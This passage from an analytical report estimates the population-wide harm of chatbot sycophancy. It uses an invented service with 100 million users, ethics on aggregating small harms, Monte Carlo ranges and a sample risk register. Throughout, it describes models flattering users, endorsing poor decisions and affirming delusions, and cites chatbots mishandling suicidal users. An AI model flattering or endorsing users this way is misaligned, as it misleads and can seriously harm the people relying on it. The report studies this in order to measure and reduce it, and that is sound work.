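Now suppose chatbots raise everyone's score by 0.1 standard deviations. The line stays where it was, so it is now only 1.9 standard deviations above the new average, and the share becomes

1 − Φ(1.9) = 2.87%.

The shift would put about 26% more people above the line, or roughly 600,000 more among 100 million users, although the typical user has moved only from the 50th percentile of the old distribution to the 54th. For a stricter line at three standard deviations, the same shift would increase the share above it by about 38%.

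Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm and cold chatbots shows how precise a trial has to be to exclude such effects. Its interval for emotional health, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations, would rule out a shift of 0.1. But a shift of 0.05 would still raise the share from 2.28% to 2.56%, which is about 280,000 more people in every 100 million.

This calculation assumes that everyone moves by the same amount. If flattery mainly harmed people already close to the line, the increase would be larger than 26%, and if it harmed only people who were otherwise doing well, the number above the line might not change. Each of the 600,000 extra people has also moved by only a tenth of a standard deviation, from just below the line to just above it, so an assessor who attributed the full burden of 600,000 serious illnesses to the chatbot would greatly exaggerate the harm.

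### One model for everyone

With ordinary accidents, one driver's bad year is partly offset by another's good year, so an insurer with millions of customers can predict its total costs quite accurately. If users' losses on the invented service were independent of each other, chance would move the yearly total of 20,000 life-years up or down by only about 2 life-years.

But the users all talk to the same model. When a company releases an update, it changes the answers everyone gets, and usually in the same direction. For n users whose individual losses have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ with each other,

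variance of the total = n × σ² × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ].

With 100 million users, even a correlation of 0.01 multiplies the variance of the total by about a million, so the standard deviation rises a thousandfold, from 2 life-years to about 2,000.

Correlation does not change the expected total if harm is proportional to exposure. Suppose the model gives harmful answers in 1% of advice conversations in half of all years and in 3% in the others. The loss is 10,000 life-years in each good year and 30,000 in each bad one, so the yearly average is still 20,000. But with the threshold of three answers, the average doubles from 430 to about 860, because the bad years add many more users above the threshold than the good years remove.

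A fault in one shared model is also easier to correct than the same fault in the habits of 100 million people. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o for all its users in about a day, but it could not have reversed a similar change in how people's friends and families gave advice.

### Effects on people who never use the chatbot

A sum over users omits the harm to other people. If a chatbot persuades someone not to apologise after a quarrel, the other person also loses something, even if they have never used a chatbot. An assessor can add these losses as a separate item. If each harmful answer also did a non-user a quarter as much harm as it did the user, the yearly loss in the example would rise from 20,000 to 25,000 life-years.

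Changes in shared norms are harder to count. If enough people get used to instant agreement, a friend who disagrees may start to seem rude, and people may become less willing to give honest advice. No single conversation causes such a change, so estimates of the harm per conversation leave it out. A randomised trial comparing a flattering chatbot with a neutral one would not detect it either, because both groups live in the same society and share its norms.

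Bales (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, discusses this kind of harm on a much larger scale in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. He separates misuse and accidents from systemic harms, which come from many people's actions without a single acute event. He argues that several AI harms could do far more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. For example, disinformation could leave people more ignorant and distrustful, making it harder for a society to agree on its problems and deal with them. Unemployment caused by AI could make people more susceptible to disinformation, which could weaken the society further in a feedback loop.

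Bales writes about catastrophe and does not discuss sycophancy. He deliberately looks at how things could go wrong, and claims only that the scenario is plausible enough to investigate. He also notes that interactions can reduce harm, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. People might likewise react to flattery by coming to value friends who are frank with them. An assessor should therefore describe possible effects on norms in words beside the total, until someone finds a way to measure them.

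### The warning from radiation protection

Radiation experts routinely add up tiny harms. They measure a person's exposure as effective dose, in sieverts, and add the doses of everyone exposed to get a collective dose. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice most countries base their rules on, assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose even at low doses. Experts call this the linear no-threshold assumption. Under it, a thousand people who receive one unit each would have as many extra cancers as ten people who receive a hundred units each.

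ICRP's *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) put the combined harm from cancer and inherited disease at about 5% per sievert. It would be easy to apply this figure to a very large population. Suppose 100 million people each receive an extra 0.01 millisieverts, which is well under a hundredth of what people typically get from natural sources in a year. The collective dose is

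100,000,000 × 0.00001 sieverts = 1,000 person-sieverts,

and 5% of that is 50 serious cases of disease.

ICRP considers it "inappropriate" to add up very low individual doses over long periods, and says in particular that nobody should calculate cancer deaths from a collective dose made up of trivial individual ones. Collective dose is meant for comparing technologies and safety procedures, mainly for workers. If one way of repairing a reactor exposes the staff to half as much radiation as another, the comparison holds even if the estimated number of cancers is wrong.

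The warning is consistent with the linear assumption because the two have different purposes. The commission has long treated the assumption as a cautious one that may be wrong but probably doesn't underestimate the risk, which makes it suitable for setting safety rules. A forecast of 50 cases needs an accurate assumption, because multiplying by 100 million turns a small error in the risk at low doses into a large error in the forecast.

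In later guidance, ICRP explains that adding doses also means assuming that a short exposure is equivalent to a long one when doses are low, and that radiation from outside the body is equivalent to radiation from substances inside it. Some effects don't follow a straight line. ICRP judges that radiation causes malformations and severe intellectual disability in unborn children only above a threshold dose.

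The calculation for sycophancy has the same form as the radiation calculation that ICRP rules out, but less evidence behind it. Radiation experts know how much harm large doses do and extrapolate linearly to small ones. Nobody has measured how many healthy life-years are lost to any amount of flattery. The estimate of 20,000 life-years for the invented service should therefore be used mainly for comparisons, such as whether one version of the model is likely to do more harm than another. A company that reported it as a count of actual losses would be making the mistake ICRP warns against.

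However, uncertainty about trivial doses is no reason to treat them as harmless. When NIRS, an American anti-nuclear campaign group, objected to a draft of the recommendations, it argued that calling a dose "trivial" was a societal and political judgement. In its view, a closed body of experts had no authority to make that judgement for members of the public who had not agreed to be exposed. The group has a point, because scientists can estimate how uncertain a small risk is without settling whether people should have to accept it.

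Researchers can sometimes establish small effects across a whole population, as they have with lead. In 2005, the epidemiologist Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled seven studies that had followed a total of 1,333 children. IQ fell by about 4 points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, and by only about 2 more as it rose from 10 to 20. The damage per microgram was greatest at low levels, whereas a threshold would mean little or no damage there. Drawing a straight line from heavily exposed children would have underestimated the harm to the rest.

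Those researchers had a blood test for exposure, a standard test for the outcome, and children with different levels of exposure whom they could follow for years. Companies could measure exposure to sycophancy from their own conversation records, but there is still no agreed outcome to measure, and no one has yet followed users for years.

### Effects too small to notice

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a loss can count even if nobody notices it. The New Statesman retells his best-known example, the Harmless Torturers. A thousand torturers have a thousand victims, who start the day in mild pain. Each victim is connected to a dial. If each torturer turned one victim's dial a thousand steps, each would obviously do something terrible. Instead, each torturer turns every victim's dial one step. No torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, but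 by the end all the victims are in agony.

Parfit concluded that it can be wrong to impose effects too small for anyone to perceive. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees but finds his three main arguments "highly questionable". One of these is that pain can become less bad by an amount too small to notice, so imperceptible harms and benefits are possible.

A related puzzle from the philosopher Warren Quinn supports that argument. A man wears a device that sends an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, and he gets $10,000 each time he moves up, so he keeps going up. At 1,000 he is in such pain that he would give back all the money to return to 0. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, replies that at least some of the steps must have made him worse off, even if he couldn't tell, because he is screaming at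 1,000 and wasn't at 0.

A chatbot user could be in a similar position. Each conversation feels pleasant and harmless, so the user never has a reason to stop at any particular one, even though they would regret the result after a thousand.

Parfit had claimed that people must sometimes consider the effects of what they do together, since no torturer's own act seems to make a difference. He later dropped this claim, writing in a 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*, that "we never need to appeal to these effects". The change matters little for a chatbot company. Unlike a single torturer, it chooses one model for all its users, so the total harm is an effect of its own decision. The argument about acting together would matter more if several companies' chatbots each did the same person a little harm.

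A more important difference is that every one of Parfit's victims in the Harmless Torturers ends up in agony. In the running example, the 20,000 lost life-years are spread over many people, and perhaps nobody loses more than a few hours. Parfit's case supports adding up tiny harms to one person, but it leaves open whether tiny harms to different people add up to something as bad as a death.

### Whether enough headaches can outweigh a death

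Norcross thinks small harms can be added together, and argues that enough mild headaches would be worse than one person's early death. A large enough number of mutilations is worse than one death. A still larger number of slightly lesser injuries is worse than those mutilations, and so on down through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, meaning that A is worse than C whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then some enormous number of headaches is worse than one death. Anyone who disagrees must either reject transitivity or name a point in the series where no number of the lesser injuries could outweigh one of the greater.

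He adds that most people already accept such trade-offs. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives each year, and its main drawback would be inconvenience to many drivers. Few people think the government is obliged to impose one. Anyone who does has to explain why the limit shouldn't be 40 or 30, or why private cars should be legal at all.

Norcross argues that it makes no moral difference that nobody knows in advance whom the higher speed limit will kill. He compares two imaginary laws. Under one, the state will execute two named people. Under the other, it will pick two names at random the day after the law passes and then execute those people. The second law is no better than the first, even though its victims are unknown when it passes.

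In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) argues from two judgements that one death is better than five million headaches. The first is that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, since about five of them would die. The second is that it seems better for five million people to run that risk than for all of them to have a bad headache, since people accept risks of that size to avoid one, for instance by driving to a chemist.

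T. M. Scanlon's contractualism takes the opposing view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that, on this view, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, and each objection is compared with the others one at a time. A million people's small objections therefore cannot be added together to outweigh one person's large objection.

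In *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram (2006) quotes Scanlon's example of a worker called Jones, who is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room and is receiving extremely painful shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer's disappointment compares with Jones's pain. Bertram doubts that most people share this conviction. Scanlon himself has become less sure of his theory's details. He writes in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025) that his formulation seems to have "some serious problems", including that it may demand too much of people, but he keeps the idea that people must be able to justify their conduct to each other.

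Contractualism seems to favour dealing with the acute incident first. Each of its 100 victims would lose 50 healthy years, and no user who loses two hours to bad advice has a comparable complaint. But the incident has only a 3% chance of happening, and contractualists disagree about whether to compare people's prospects beforehand or the outcomes they end up with. Beforehand, each user of the service has a 3 in 100 million chance of dying in the incident each year, an expected loss of 47 seconds. The same user can expect to lose an hour and three quarters to sycophancy. If we should compare prospects, every user has a stronger complaint about sycophancy than about the incident, and we can reach that conclusion without adding harms across people.

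### A middle position

Many people find both views too extreme. They would let one person die to save a great many others from paralysis, but not to spare people a headache, no matter how many. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve turned this pattern into a rule he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. He introduced it in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014) and applied it to health spending in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015).

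Under the rule, everyone who stands to gain or lose has a claim. A person's claim is stronger the more they would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. The decision-maker adds up only the relevant claims and chooses the option with the larger sum.

Voorhoeve decides what is strong enough by imagining a person who may give their own interests extra weight, but only as much as morality allows. Someone facing paralysis may use their own resources to prevent it instead of saving a stranger's life, so paralysis is relevant to death. A headache is not relevant to death, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid one.

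In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, 64% gave the pair of answers that fits this rule. 31% would save the one life in both cases, and about 5% thought that enough headaches could outweigh the life. Voorhoeve acknowledges that the sample is unrepresentative, and people interested in the question were probably more likely to answer.

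Critics point out that, oddly, adding an option can change which of the existing options the rule supports. Suppose a thousand cases of paralysis outweigh one death, and a billion lost fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paralysis, but a lost finger is too minor to count against a death. Under the rule, if we can prevent only the lost fingers or the paralysis, we should save the fingers. If we could save the one life instead, we should prevent the paralysis, even though that doesn't save the life. Voorhoeve replies that ordinary morality works the same way. Someone may be free to keep their spare room empty rather than give it to a refugee. If a friend to whom they owe a favour then asks to stay, they may no longer keep the room empty, but they may give it to the refugee instead of the friend.

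Joe Horton argues that any such rule also faces a "fatal dilemma" when groups of claims grow or merge. Under one version of the rule, a losing group can become the winner even though the claims added to it are fewer and weaker than those added to the other group. Under another, two losing groups can win when combined. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, disputes that this is fatal. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, tries to derive such a rule from contractualism, and Mann (2026) defends a version of it in a doctoral thesis.

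Under Voorhoeve's rule, the invented service's total of 20,000 life-years is much less informative than it looks. The table shows three ways that total could be divided among users.

| How users bear the loss | People who lose | Loss for each | Can it outweigh a death under Voorhoeve's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly among everyone who gets a harmful answer | 64 million | Just under 3 hours | No |
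| Long depressions or broken relationships | 40,000 | Half a healthy year | Unclear |
| Early deaths | 400 | 50 healthy years | Yes |

On Norcross's view, all three rows are equally bad. On Voorhoeve's view, the harms in the first row might count for nothing against the incident. The average loss per answer is the same in all three rows, so it can't show which row describes what is actually happening.

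Voorhoeve discusses a similar case when he answers the objection that public health systems do treat minor ailments. A cold can turn into a life-threatening lung infection. In a large enough population, some people are certain to develop one, and their claims are relevant even though most colds are trivial. Under the rule, spending on minor ailments is wrong only when it competes with saving lives. In 1990, Oregon officials caused public outrage by recommending, on grounds of cost-effectiveness, that the state's Medicaid programme rank tooth capping above treatment for appendicitis.

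### Reporting the total and who bears it

A company can fill in its register without settling this dispute. It can record both the yearly total and how the loss is distributed across people, so that readers with different views have the figures they need. The next table does this for the running example, using an invented total and split.

| Loss per person in a year | People harmed by sycophancy | Their total loss, in life-years | Expected victims of the incident | Their total loss, in life-years |
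|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under a day | 60 million | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| A day to a year | 200,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Over a year | 150 | 6,000 | 3 | 150 |
| Total | About 60 million | 20,000 | 3 | 150 |

The register should also record that the incident's three expected deaths represent a 3% chance of 100 deaths. It should list benefits in separate rows. If the team subtracts them from the harms instead, the comfort that millions of people get from a supportive answer could cancel out a few deaths in the total, and a reader who agrees with Scanlon could not tell that this had happened.

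With this split, the moral dispute does not affect the ranking. A reader who thinks that losses of less than a day can't count against a death will exclude the first row, and a stricter reader will also exclude the second. Even then, the 6,000 life-years in the third row are 40 times the incident's 150.

The ranking would change for the stricter reader only if fewer than four people a year, or one user in 25 million, suffered the worst losses, which average 40 healthy years each. No feasible trial could detect a harm that rare, so the company would have to investigate individual deaths and breakdowns to look for it.

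## Estimating the yearly harm across all users

A company can replace the cell in its matrix with an estimate of the yearly burden, the total harm it expects sycophancy to cause across all users in a year. The basic formula has four inputs:

yearly burden = users × advice conversations per user × share with a harmful answer × average loss per harmful answer.

With the invented service's inputs (100 million users, 50 conversations, 2% and 0.0002 life-years), this gives the 20,000 healthy life-years used so far.

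Because the four inputs are multiplied, an error in any one changes the total by the same proportion, and the last two are hard to measure. The average loss also has to cover both light and heavy users, because harm may not increase in proportion to use.

### Finding the inputs

The company can count its users, but it has to count them over a year because a weekly figure leaves out people who use the service only occasionally. It may also count a person more than once if they have several accounts.

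An AI company can estimate the number of advice conversations by sorting a random sample of its records by topic. Outside estimates are a poor substitute because they depend so much on definitions. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, puts companionship at 2% to 24% of chatbot use.

People or an AI model can estimate the share of harmful answers by rating a sample of advice conversations. Chance error is small in a large sample. If 2% of 10,000 sampled answers are harmful, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7% to 2.3%. Rating errors matter more. Raters who wrongly flag 1% of harmless answers would add 49 million false cases a year to the 100 million real ones. The team therefore needs a written definition of a harmful answer and has to check how often its raters misapply it.

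No company can read the average loss from its records, so the team has to find out what happened to people after the conversation and then express that as lost health.

### From symptoms to healthy life-years

Health researchers make this conversion with disability weights, which range from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. The loss from an illness is its weight multiplied by the number of years it lasts.

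The Global Burden of Disease study bases its weights on surveys in which members of the public read descriptions of two people and choose the healthier one. It gives a mild episode of depression a weight of about 0.15, a moderate one 0.4 and a severe one 0.66. Someone who is severely depressed for nine months therefore loses 0.66 × 0.75, or about half a healthy life-year.

Readers can also use the weights to judge whether an assumed loss is plausible. Two weeks of mild depression amount to a loss of 0.15 × 2/52, or about 0.006 life-years. The running example's average loss of 0.0002 life-years per harmful answer would be right if one harmful answer in 29 caused such an episode and the others did nothing. Many readers will find that rate high. If the average loss were a tenth as large, the rate would be one in 290.

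Disability weights measure lost health, but much of the harm sycophancy may cause isn't a loss of health. A user who refuses to apologise and loses a friend has lost no healthy life-years unless they also become ill. The team could invent a weight for a lost friendship, but nobody could check it. It is better to record these harms beside the total in their own units, such as relationships ended, apologies not made or points of social satisfaction.

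Another option is a broader measure of well-being. The UK Treasury lets officials count changes in life satisfaction, where one unit is a one-point change on a 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. This would capture some of the damage to relationships. But depression lowers life satisfaction too, so a team that added this measure to life-years would count some harms twice.

### An estimate built from public data

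*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar calculation for a more serious problem. It estimates how many conversations there are each year in the United States in which a user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them.

The estimate combines partial sources because no complete data were found. It starts with ChatGPT's weekly users for each month, takes the 18% who live in the United States, and scales the result up to cover other chatbots. This gives 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. These numbers are then multiplied by OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and by the share of bad answers in OpenAI's tests, estimated at 60% until July 2025, 20%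 in August and September, and 8% after that.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations the chatbot handled badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share handled badly | 60% | 33% |

The chatbots improved, but use grew faster, so the number of badly handled conversations still rose. A register would therefore show progress or worsening results depending on whether it recorded only the failure rate or only the total.

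The figure of 4 million is probably too high, because OpenAI's tests used deliberately difficult conversations. It also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Most importantly, it counts bad answers rather than injuries. Calculating the burden would require an estimate of how much harm each bad answer does, which is missing both here and for sycophancy.

News reports would have led to a very different estimate. The researchers counted four people harmed in the United States in 2025 after removing duplicates and general stories from the OECD's database of AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues note that such databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. They recommend surveys and company data for harms that are too diffuse or private for anyone to report.

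### Harm that would have happened anyway

The register should contain only the harm that the product causes. If the team measures how badly off users are after a harmful answer, the formula needs a fifth input, the share of the loss that the product causes. In the running example, this share is 100% because the 0.0002 life-years are by definition a loss due to the answer.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) build this adjustment into every estimate. They estimate a risk without AI, then with AI, and treat the difference as AI's contribution. For cyberattacks, their main application, they can base the first estimate on past attacks, but nobody has comparable records of the harm bad personal advice did before chatbots.

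The estimate also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. Someone without a chatbot might ask a friend, search a forum or ask nobody. In the tests of advice requests described earlier, people explicitly endorsed the user in about 12% of their answers and models did so in about 25%. If every user would otherwise have asked a person, and a person's endorsement did as much harm as a model's, the product would be responsible for about half of the loss. A company deciding whether to retrain its model should instead compare it with the retrained version, since it is not deciding whether to withdraw the service.

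The share could be negative. If most users would otherwise have used a rival chatbot that flatters them more, the product reduces the total harm from sycophancy, even though its own answers still do damage.

### Serious harm to a few and slight harm to many

Suppose, in a simpler split of the 20,000 life-years than the one used earlier, that 10,000 users lose half a healthy year each.

Serious tail: 10,000 × 0.5 = 5,000 life-years

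Spread remainder: 100,000,000 harmful answers × 0.00015 = 15,000 life-years

The remainder comes to about two hours for each of the 64 million users who get a harmful answer. The company needs a separate register line for each part because it has to investigate them differently. Only one user in 10,000 is in the tail, so a trial with 1,000 participants would probably include none of them. It would then put the average loss at 0.00015 life-years instead of 0.0002 and miss a quarter of the harm. Case reports would miss the remainder instead, because nobody reports such a small loss.

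*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 case reports, and its survey includes a form for parents, siblings and partners of the person affected. The form covers which chatbot the person used, whether they thought it was conscious, how their behaviour changed and what kind of harm followed. Such reports help a team describe the most severe cases and estimate how much each person loses. The team can't use them to estimate how common the harm is, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported.

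The company can check the size of the tail against its own records. If the invented service had the same rate of possible psychosis or mania that OpenAI reports, about 70,000 users would show signs in a given week. A tail of 10,000 would mean the chatbot had caused or seriously worsened one person's illness for every seven people in that weekly count. An assessor who finds this too high should lower the number and leave the rest unchanged.

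Murray and colleagues also recommend modelling extreme harms separately. Their experts estimate averages, and Murray and colleagues warn that this probably understates the total when a few cases are far worse than the rest. The company could divide the tail again, since 50 deaths that each lose 50 healthy years would make up half of the tail's harm.

### How far off the total could be

Suppose the team thinks the share of harmful answers could be from 0.5% to 5%, and the average loss from 0.00002 to 0.001 life-years (about ten minutes to almost nine hours). It keeps the other two inputs fixed because it can count them.

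| Share of harmful answers | Loss of 0.00002 per answer | Loss of 0.001 per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | 25,000 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 250,000 |

The highest total is 500 times the lowest, but even the lowest is more than three times the acute incident's expected loss of 150 life-years, so sycophancy ranks first throughout the table.

That ranking depends on how much of the loss the product causes. If it causes only a tenth, the lowest total falls from 500 to 50 and the incident ranks first. At the low end, the two risks tie when the product causes 30% of the loss. With the original inputs, the order would change only if the product caused less than 1% of the loss.

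### Simulating the total

The highest and lowest totals in the table occur only when two inputs are at their limits at once, which is unlikely. Monte Carlo simulation shows how likely each total is. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, favoring more plausible values, and multiplies the inputs to get a total. It repeats this many thousands of times and records every total.

The team first has to say how plausible the values are. Where data are missing, Murray and colleagues ask each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how sure they are that the true value lies in that range. The experts estimate alone, discuss their reasons and then revise. In each run, the researchers take all the inputs from a single expert, so that one expert's optimism about one input isn't mixed with another's pessimism about a different input. To test whether a reviewer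 was paying attention, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three.

For the invented service, suppose the team is 90% sure that each input lies within its range, and thinks each middle value is as likely to be double the true value as half of it. Half of the simulated totals then exceed 11,000 life-years, and 90% lie between about 1,200 and 108,000. A few very large totals raise the average to 29,000. Expected loss is an average, so 29,000 is the figure to compare with the incident's 150 life-years.

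Other assumptions give other averages. Murray and colleagues describe some quantities with a PERT distribution, whose average is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6.

If the ends of the ranges are firm limits and the original inputs are the most likely values, the average share is 2.25%, the average loss is about 0.0003 life-years and the expected total is about 34,000 life-years.

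Krisper recommends showing the results as a loss exceedance curve, which gives the chance that losses will exceed each amount. A company can compare this curve with the losses it is willing to accept. The next table gives some points on the curve. The third column assumes that the share of the loss caused by the product is equally likely to be anything from 10% to 100%.

| Yearly loss, in life-years | Chance that sycophancy exceeds it, if the product causes the whole loss | Chance if the product causes 10–100% of the loss | Chance that the incident exceeds it |
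|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 99.9% | 99% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 87% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 53% | 34% | 0% |
| 20,000 | 34% | 19% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 6% | 2% | 0% |

The percentages for the two risks mean different things. The incident either happens or doesn't, and more research wouldn't settle which. Sycophancy does some harm every year, and its percentages reflect the team's uncertainty about how much, so better measurements would narrow the curve.

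### Finding the inputs that matter most

Sensitivity analysis shows which input contributes most to the uncertainty. In the simplest version, the team changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values.

| Input | Range | Yearly loss, in life-years |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per harmful answer | 0.00002–0.001 | 2,000–100,000 |
| Share of harmful answers | 0.5–5% | 5,000–50,000 |
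| Share of the loss that the product causes | 10–100% | 2,000–20,000 |

The company would learn most by measuring the loss per answer, although the share of harmful answers is easier to study. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion study to the one by Murray and colleagues, likewise analyses how much each factor adds to the uncertainty about cyberattacks.

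The analysis so far treats the inputs as independent, but they may be linked. If the team defines a harmful answer broadly, it will find more of them, and most of the extra ones will be mild. The highest share would then go with the lowest average loss, and vice versa. The total would lie between 5,000 and 25,000 life-years, rather than between 500 and 250,000.

A simulation also can't allow for possibilities that the team leaves out. Every range above assumes that flattery does at least some harm. If the team thinks there is a 20% chance that flattery does no lasting harm, the chance that the loss from sycophancy exceeds the incident's 150 life-years falls from 99% to 79%, and the expected loss falls by a fifth. With so little direct evidence of the harm, this possibility can matter more than the exact limits of the ranges.

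### How other methods treat gradual harm

Murray and colleagues designed their method for cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. They do not claim it works for more diffuse risks that build up through a chain of effects, such as disruption of the labour market. Their formula multiplies how often a chain of events begins, how likely it is to finish and how much damage it then does. An assessor can apply that formula to a single bad answer, but not to a slow change in how people treat each other.

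*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* describes a broader assessment, based on a method from industries such as nuclear power and spaceflight. Engineers in those industries trace the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate the chance of each step. In the AI version, assessors work through a list of a system's abilities, knowledge and means of acting, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they describe how harm could occur, then choose one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels.

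The method covers gradual harm. Assessors can consider "accumulation", in which small harms build up into a large one, and "correlation", in which a fault missed in testing appears once a system makes similar decisions for very many users. One example is a medical system whose slightly biased diagnoses add up to a disadvantage for a whole group of patients.

But the final step is still a matrix. Severity level 2 starts at 20 deaths and level 3 at 700. If the team counts every 50 life-years lost as one death, sycophancy's yearly burden equals 400 deaths, which is level 2. This harm is practically certain, so it gets the highest likelihood level and a risk level of 5. The incident would kill 100 people, which is also severity level 2. Its 3% chance puts it one likelihood level lower, but its risk level is also 5. The two risks get the same rating, although sycophancy's expected loss is 133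 times as large. The assessment preserves the reasoning behind each rating, so a careful reader could still find the difference.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 paper from Oxford and other institutions, describes unsolved problems and deliberately proposes no solutions. One problem is how to judge a system's overall risk when its risks include financial loss, physical injury, rights violations and diffuse harms such as loss of trust. Safety engineers sometimes add up weighted risks, but according to the paper there is little research on whether that works for advanced AI.

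The paper also points out that harm can come from everything a system does over time. Its example is a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of separate conversations with ChatGPT. Developers often test safeguards on short exchanges, which could miss a pattern like this. Multiplying the number of conversations by an average loss could miss it too, which is another reason to count rare, serious cases by person.

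### The charge of false precision

A critic can fairly object that a figure like 20,000 life-years looks like a measurement but isn't one. The Oxford paper warns that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and seem more precise than they are, especially when companies use them to compare unlike risks or divide up a budget. A simulation can make this worse, because thousands of runs and a smooth curve may distract readers from the guessed ranges behind them.

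When experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate and report that the evidence can't support one. The range from 500 to 250,000 spans a factor of 500, so it is too wide for an estimate under their rule.

The rule was designed for deciding whether a harm is growing, and it makes sense for that purpose. But a company with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on sycophancy even if it declines to estimate the harm. A blank line will probably get no money, and a score of "5 green" implies that the harm is small without showing any evidence. Even a very wide range can also be enough to compare two risks. If every plausible total were above 150, the team could rank the two risks without knowing the exact total.

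Numerical estimates are also easier to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage from cyberattacks. If the damage doesn't rise, the researchers know the model needs correcting, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage could fit almost any result. This argument is weaker for sycophancy because nobody records its total harm. The company can still test individual inputs, for instance by running a trial to check the loss per answer that the register assumes.

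The team can avoid the worst of the problem by rounding heavily and always printing the central figure with its range. The averages of 29,000 and 34,000 came from the same ranges, so even the first digit is doubtful. If the range for sycophancy includes the other risk's expected loss, as it does when the product causes only a tenth of the harm, the team should note in the register that the ranking of the two risks is uncertain.

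### Keeping benefits separate

The team can estimate the benefits of supportive answers with the same formula. Suppose the service gives 500 million comforting answers a year, each worth 0.00002 healthy life-years, or about ten minutes. The total benefit would be 10,000 life-years, and subtracting it from the harm would leave a net harm of 10,000 life-years.

A single net figure would hide how much the company could improve the service. A service that does 110,000 life-years of harm and 100,000 of good has the same net result as one that does 10,000 of harm and no good, but it has far more room for improvement. The net figure would also leave out benefits that the team can't yet estimate, such as the reduction in suicidal thoughts that some users report, according to *Technological folie à deux*.

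Separate figures also make it easier to judge a proposed change. Suppose a less flattering model would halve the harm and keep 80% of the comfort. It would prevent 10,000 life-years of harm and give up 2,000 life-years of comfort, so the change would be worth making. The net figure of 10,000 isn't enough to work this out, because the calculation needs separate totals for harm and comfort.

Subtracting benefits is different from allowing for harm that would have happened anyway. If a chatbot replaces a friend who gives equally bad advice, it hasn't caused the resulting loss, so the loss doesn't belong in the register. But a chatbot that misleads one user has still harmed that user, even if it comforts another. Mengesha and colleagues recommend considering net harm, meaning AI's harm minus the harm it avoids by displacing other causes. The company can report that figure too, as long as readers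 can see what went into it.

### A completed register line

The table below shows the invented service's entry for sycophancy, with one column for each part of the harm and one for the total. The ranges assume that the tail always makes up a quarter of the loss, a simplification the team should drop once it has better data.

| Field | Serious harm to a few | Slight harm to many | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
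| Scenario | The model repeatedly affirms a delusion or a dangerous plan, and the user becomes seriously ill or dies | The model endorses a poor decision or a one-sided story, and the user ends up slightly worse off | All sycophancy |
| Unit | One seriously harmed user | One harmful answer | One year of the whole service |
| Population and period | 100 million users, one year | 100 million users, one year | 100 million users, one year |
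| Expected number | 10,000 | 100 million | – |
| Average loss, in life-years | 0.5 | 0.00015 | – |
| Yearly burden, in life-years | 5,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| Range | About 100–60,000 | About 400–190,000 | 500–250,000 |
| Yearly burden if the product causes only a tenth of the loss | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Compared with | The same users without the service | The same users without the service | The same users without the service |
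| Harms not in the total | Distress to family and friends | Worse judgement, fewer apologies, damaged relationships | Effects on shared norms |
| Benefits, not subtracted | Crises prevented: no estimate | Comfort: 10,000 life-years | At least 10,000 life-years |
| Least certain input | Share of serious cases that the chatbot causes or worsens | Average loss per answer | Share of the loss that the product causes |
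| Rank against the acute incident (150 life-years) | Probably higher | Probably higher | Higher, unless several inputs are near their lowest values or flattery does no lasting harm |
| Planned response | Investigate serious cases; improve answers to users in crisis | Test a less flattering model; measure its effect on users | Reduce sycophancy |
| Owner | Head of user safety | Head of model behaviour | Chief risk officer |

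## Tracking a slow harm and deciding when to act

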